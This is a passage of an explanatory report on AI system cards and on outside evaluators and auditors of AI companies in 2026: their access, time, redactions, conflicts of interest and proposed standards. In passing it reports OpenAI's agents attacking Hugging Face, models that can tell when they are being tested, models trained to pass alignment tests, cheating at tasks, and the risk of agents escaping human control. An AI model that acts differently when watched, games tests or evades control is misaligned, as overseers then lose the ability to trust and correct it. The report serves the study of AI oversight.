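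Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. However, Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored much lower.

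### Whether longer cards tell readers more

A long card, such as Anthropic's 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, contains more claims that somebody might later show to be false, and it gives specialists details that a summary would leave out. But it also gives a company more room to surround an unfavourable result with favourable ones.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish many test results but say too little about how they got them for an outsider to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Suppose that a model can answer 60% of new questions, and that it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. Its score will be

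0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%

A single sentence about the overlap would tell a reader more about this score than another 50 pages of similar scores.

Averages can hide important results too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that safety decisions often depend on one particular danger, and an overall score can't show how a model handles it. A model that refuses 99% of requests for hateful jokes and 51% of requests for help with weapons has the same average as one that refuses 75% of both.

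What an outsider can check depends on what the claim is about.

| Claim in a system card | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| A score on a public benchmark | The released model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules |
| The model hadn't seen the test questions | The training data |
| A result on the company's own test for weapons knowledge | The test, and often a copy of the model without safeguards |
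| New training made the model refuse more harmful requests | The model before and after that training |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The evidence, and an agreed standard for "acceptable" |

The first claim is the only one that almost anyone can check. Wang and colleagues, who had no connection with a university or an AI company, measured models' general knowledge themselves instead of relying on model cards. But even this kind of check can be difficult. Desai and colleagues' rankings agreed well with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project, on ten benchmarks (an average correlation of 0.74) but poorly on four others (0.25), probably because the two teams worded their prompts differently. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of results. Still, an outsider who gets a different score from the company's may not have shown that the company's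 claim is false.

The claims that matter most for catastrophic risk are further down the table, and outsiders can't check them unless the company grants access. Readers without access can still compare a new card with the previous one. If a test is missing from the new card, the company should be able to explain whether it dropped the test because every model now passes or because the new model did badly.

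## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

Only someone the company lets in can check the most important claims in a system card. AI companies have been letting in more outside evaluators, who test a model or examine the developer's safety practices. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their job as confirming claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or adding evidence about them. That description covers both a biologist who questions a finished model for four days and a team that spends months inside the company reading training records.

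### One phrase for very different checks

Some evaluators test a model shortly before its release. Others review the company's own risk report or investigate an incident. Embedded evaluators work inside the company while it trains its models. A company can describe any of this as third-party testing, because nobody controls how the phrase is used. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said there were no standards for how they work with companies or for what their reports include.

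Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious hidden fault. A four-day test would find it one time in five, and a team with months of inside access would find it seven times in ten. If the evaluators report no fault, the chance that the model has one anyway is

after the short test: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) = 17%

after the long one: (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

A reader who knows only that outsiders tested the model, and who thinks both kinds of test are equally common, should put the chance at 12%. The company that chose the short test then looks safer than it should, and the company that gave evaluators more access gets too little credit, so both have a reason to choose the short test next time.

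### Four days, six days and eleven weeks

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting the conditions of an evaluation, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

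Three investigators examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they at first had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

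METR spent much longer at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The table compares that assessment with the terms of a pilot that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, was due to start with OpenAI in early December 2026. The details of the assessment come from METR and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the pilot's terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

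| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, plus about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and many records of earlier training and test runs |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing and provides workspace |
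| Right to publish | METR publishes its own conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can withhold | Any non-public information in the report | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information |

Both evaluators kept the right to tell readers whether the company's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because outsiders have no other way to learn about a model the company hasn't released. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers will see them.

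### What METR found at Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading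 indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but sounded more certain than the private version, and a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because the promises of delay in version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy apply to models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

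Readers can't retrace how METR reached its main conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

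Both reasons are believable, but outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. They have to trust METR, which has given them some grounds to do so by publishing a less reassuring account than the company's own. Redaction doesn't have to be this heavy. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

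### What the tests can't establish

Evaluators doubt how much their tests can show. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the specific settings where researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI properly. Each added layer, from a model to a system to a group of agents, adds more sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them while the models think nobody is watching.

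In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the existing alignment tests. The auditors' readings in Gujarat could be shown to be false because there was an agreed way to measure dust and a legal limit to compare it with, whereas neither exists for loss-of-control risk.

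Her objection applies less to questions of fact about the company. An outsider with access can already find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its safeguards were switched on, and whether its public report matches its private one. Even on the models' behaviour, the evidence has some value. Mallen thinks it shows fairly strongly that current models, when they cheat at a task, aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond that task.

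### Who pays, and who can say no

METR's *Featured Research* page says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Refusing fees removes the incentive to please paying clients that credit rating agencies had before 2008, but the company still decides which evaluators get access. An evaluator that annoys one of the few leading developers could lose access to much of what it studies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

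The consulting firm Accenture has more conventional conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still endanger its other business with the company.

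Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees who merely suspect he is right will tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never find out what they left out.

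### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open, so the evaluators had at least a little bargaining power.

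Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. This engagement is separate from the eleven-week assessment, which began before the pledge. OpenAI made a similar announcement on 16 November, covering METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's for Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The details of Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Some of the details of METR's terms come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

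| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Data, code and models relevant to four agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
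| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Information from conversations | Covered by the same redaction rules | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing it |

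In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

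Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, thinks OpenAI may have met its commitments to the White House but has not met Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the work, because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it and he considers the evaluators credible. He is least impressed by the deal with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience, and he compares this to contract work.

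OpenAI calls all four arrangements "embedded assessments", and Anthropic uses "embedded" for METR's and Accenture's work. A reader who learns the word from METR's terms at Anthropic will expect too much of the other arrangements. The evaluators have reduced this confusion by publishing their terms. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the limited access was a first step or all that OpenAI meant to offer.

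In both companies, management chooses the evaluator and could decline to invite it back. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and according to Transluce it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. For the most part, nobody rechecks the evaluators' work. OpenAI's four evaluators have different tasks: Apollo looks for subversion, METR studies the company's largest training run by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Transluce reviews alignment tests, and Goodfire examines the models' internals. So if one of them made a serious mistake, the others probably wouldn't notice. An evaluator that wrote a false report would mainly risk its reputation, and only if somebody discovered the error.

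### The White House Accord and the proposed standards body

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its steps is for the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The phrase covers both an auditor, who would normally compare a company with a fixed standard, and an evaluator, who may be exploring questions that have no standard yet. A company could therefore promise much more than the accord requires, deliver less than it promised, and still comply with the accord. OpenAI has said that its four pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

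Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That body writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who pay for it. It can expel brokers, and American law makes it very hard for them to stay in business afterward. An AI standards body that companies could leave without consequence would lack this threat and be more like Responsible Care.

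Elon Musk has proposed that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Competitors have the necessary skills and a reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate the faults they find, or to test each other leniently if they all have something to hide. And a company that worries about what METR might reveal to a rival is unlikely to want that rival testing its models.

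Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour by itself. Someone also has to set standards for measurement, tell the people affected when a model fails, and make the company fix the problem. Without these steps, she expects evaluation to end up as a "checkbox exercise". In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was prepared to punish, which supports her view.

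### Audits required by law

When NPR interviewed evaluators in autumn 2026, no law yet required AI companies to let them in, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

Illinois's AI bill, SB 315, provides for annual audits from 2028. It was still waiting for the governor's signature when CIO Dive reported on it in 2026. California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of auditors.

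A law requiring AI companies to be audited might still let them choose their auditors. Gujarat's plants also had to file an audit every year, and they looked for firms that would report an acceptable figure. The requirement's value also depends on the standard the auditors apply. If they check a company against its own safety framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by rewriting the framework.

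A registry can give auditors a listing they could lose for filing false reports. As with the fines in the ferry harbour, the threat of removal is weak if false reports are unlikely to be discovered. Without back-checks, a registry would therefore do little to deter them, though it would let customers and officials see who is doing the auditing.

### Levels of assurance

If nobody controls what gets called an audit, one remedy is to give weak and strong audits different names. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that develops standards for AI auditing, has proposed numbered levels of assurance. They range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

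In the earlier example, labels would let a reader put the chance of a hidden fault at 17% after the short test and 7% after the long one, instead of 12% after either. A company that allowed the long test would get credit for it. But readers would need to see the findings along with the level, because the level would describe only how thorough the audit was, and even a dangerous model could be audited very thoroughly.

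Anthropic already uses a scheme of this kind, with three tiers, for its own evaluators. At the first tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is at the third tier, which adds employee-like access. The tiers are informative, but Anthropic wrote them and decides which evaluators belong in each. If other companies write their own, a "tier two" evaluation could mean something different at each company.

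AEF-1 takes a simpler approach, in which an evaluator answers a list of questions about its access, time and conflicts of interest, and readers judge for themselves. Weak terms are harder to hide when there is no overall label. But few customers or legislators will read the answers, and a single number would be more useful to them. Companies would have a reason to manipulate that number, though. A company that wanted the highest level might meet its formal requirements, such as a minimum number of days or interviews, while denying evaluators access to the most revealing staff and records. Whoever owned the scale would have to keep revising it, as Euro NCAP does with its stars, and would need an income that didn't come from the companies seeking high levels.

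### Secrecy, security and a shortage of evaluators

Companies object to outside evaluation because evaluators need to see information that would be valuable to competitors. Anthropic responds with a comparison to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, so the public benefits from the examination even if it never reads the report. METR can't order a company to change, so if the company redacts the evidence, METR can influence it only through whatever conclusions remain.

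Cotra objects to secrecy because she thinks people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on the opaque judgment of a few insiders. Her argument is strongest for evidence about whether tests and safeguards work, which other researchers could build on. It is weaker for details about how to speed up training, where McCandlish's worry about helping other developers deserves more weight.

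Every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another place where somebody could steal them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues working with the company on other projects. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides on site, which should also reduce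 the risk of theft.

The shortage of evaluators may be harder to solve. One group, METR, is embedded at Anthropic, reviews the company's risk reports, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and plans two assessments at OpenAI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money, because independent evaluation has no viable business model. Anthropic and Accenture are offering a great deal of money, but on terms that other evaluators consider a conflict of interest. AI companies could instead pay into a common fund that someone else distributes, much as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had enough audit firms to draw from, but an AI company drawing from a handful of qualified groups would often get one that was already working for it or for a competitor.
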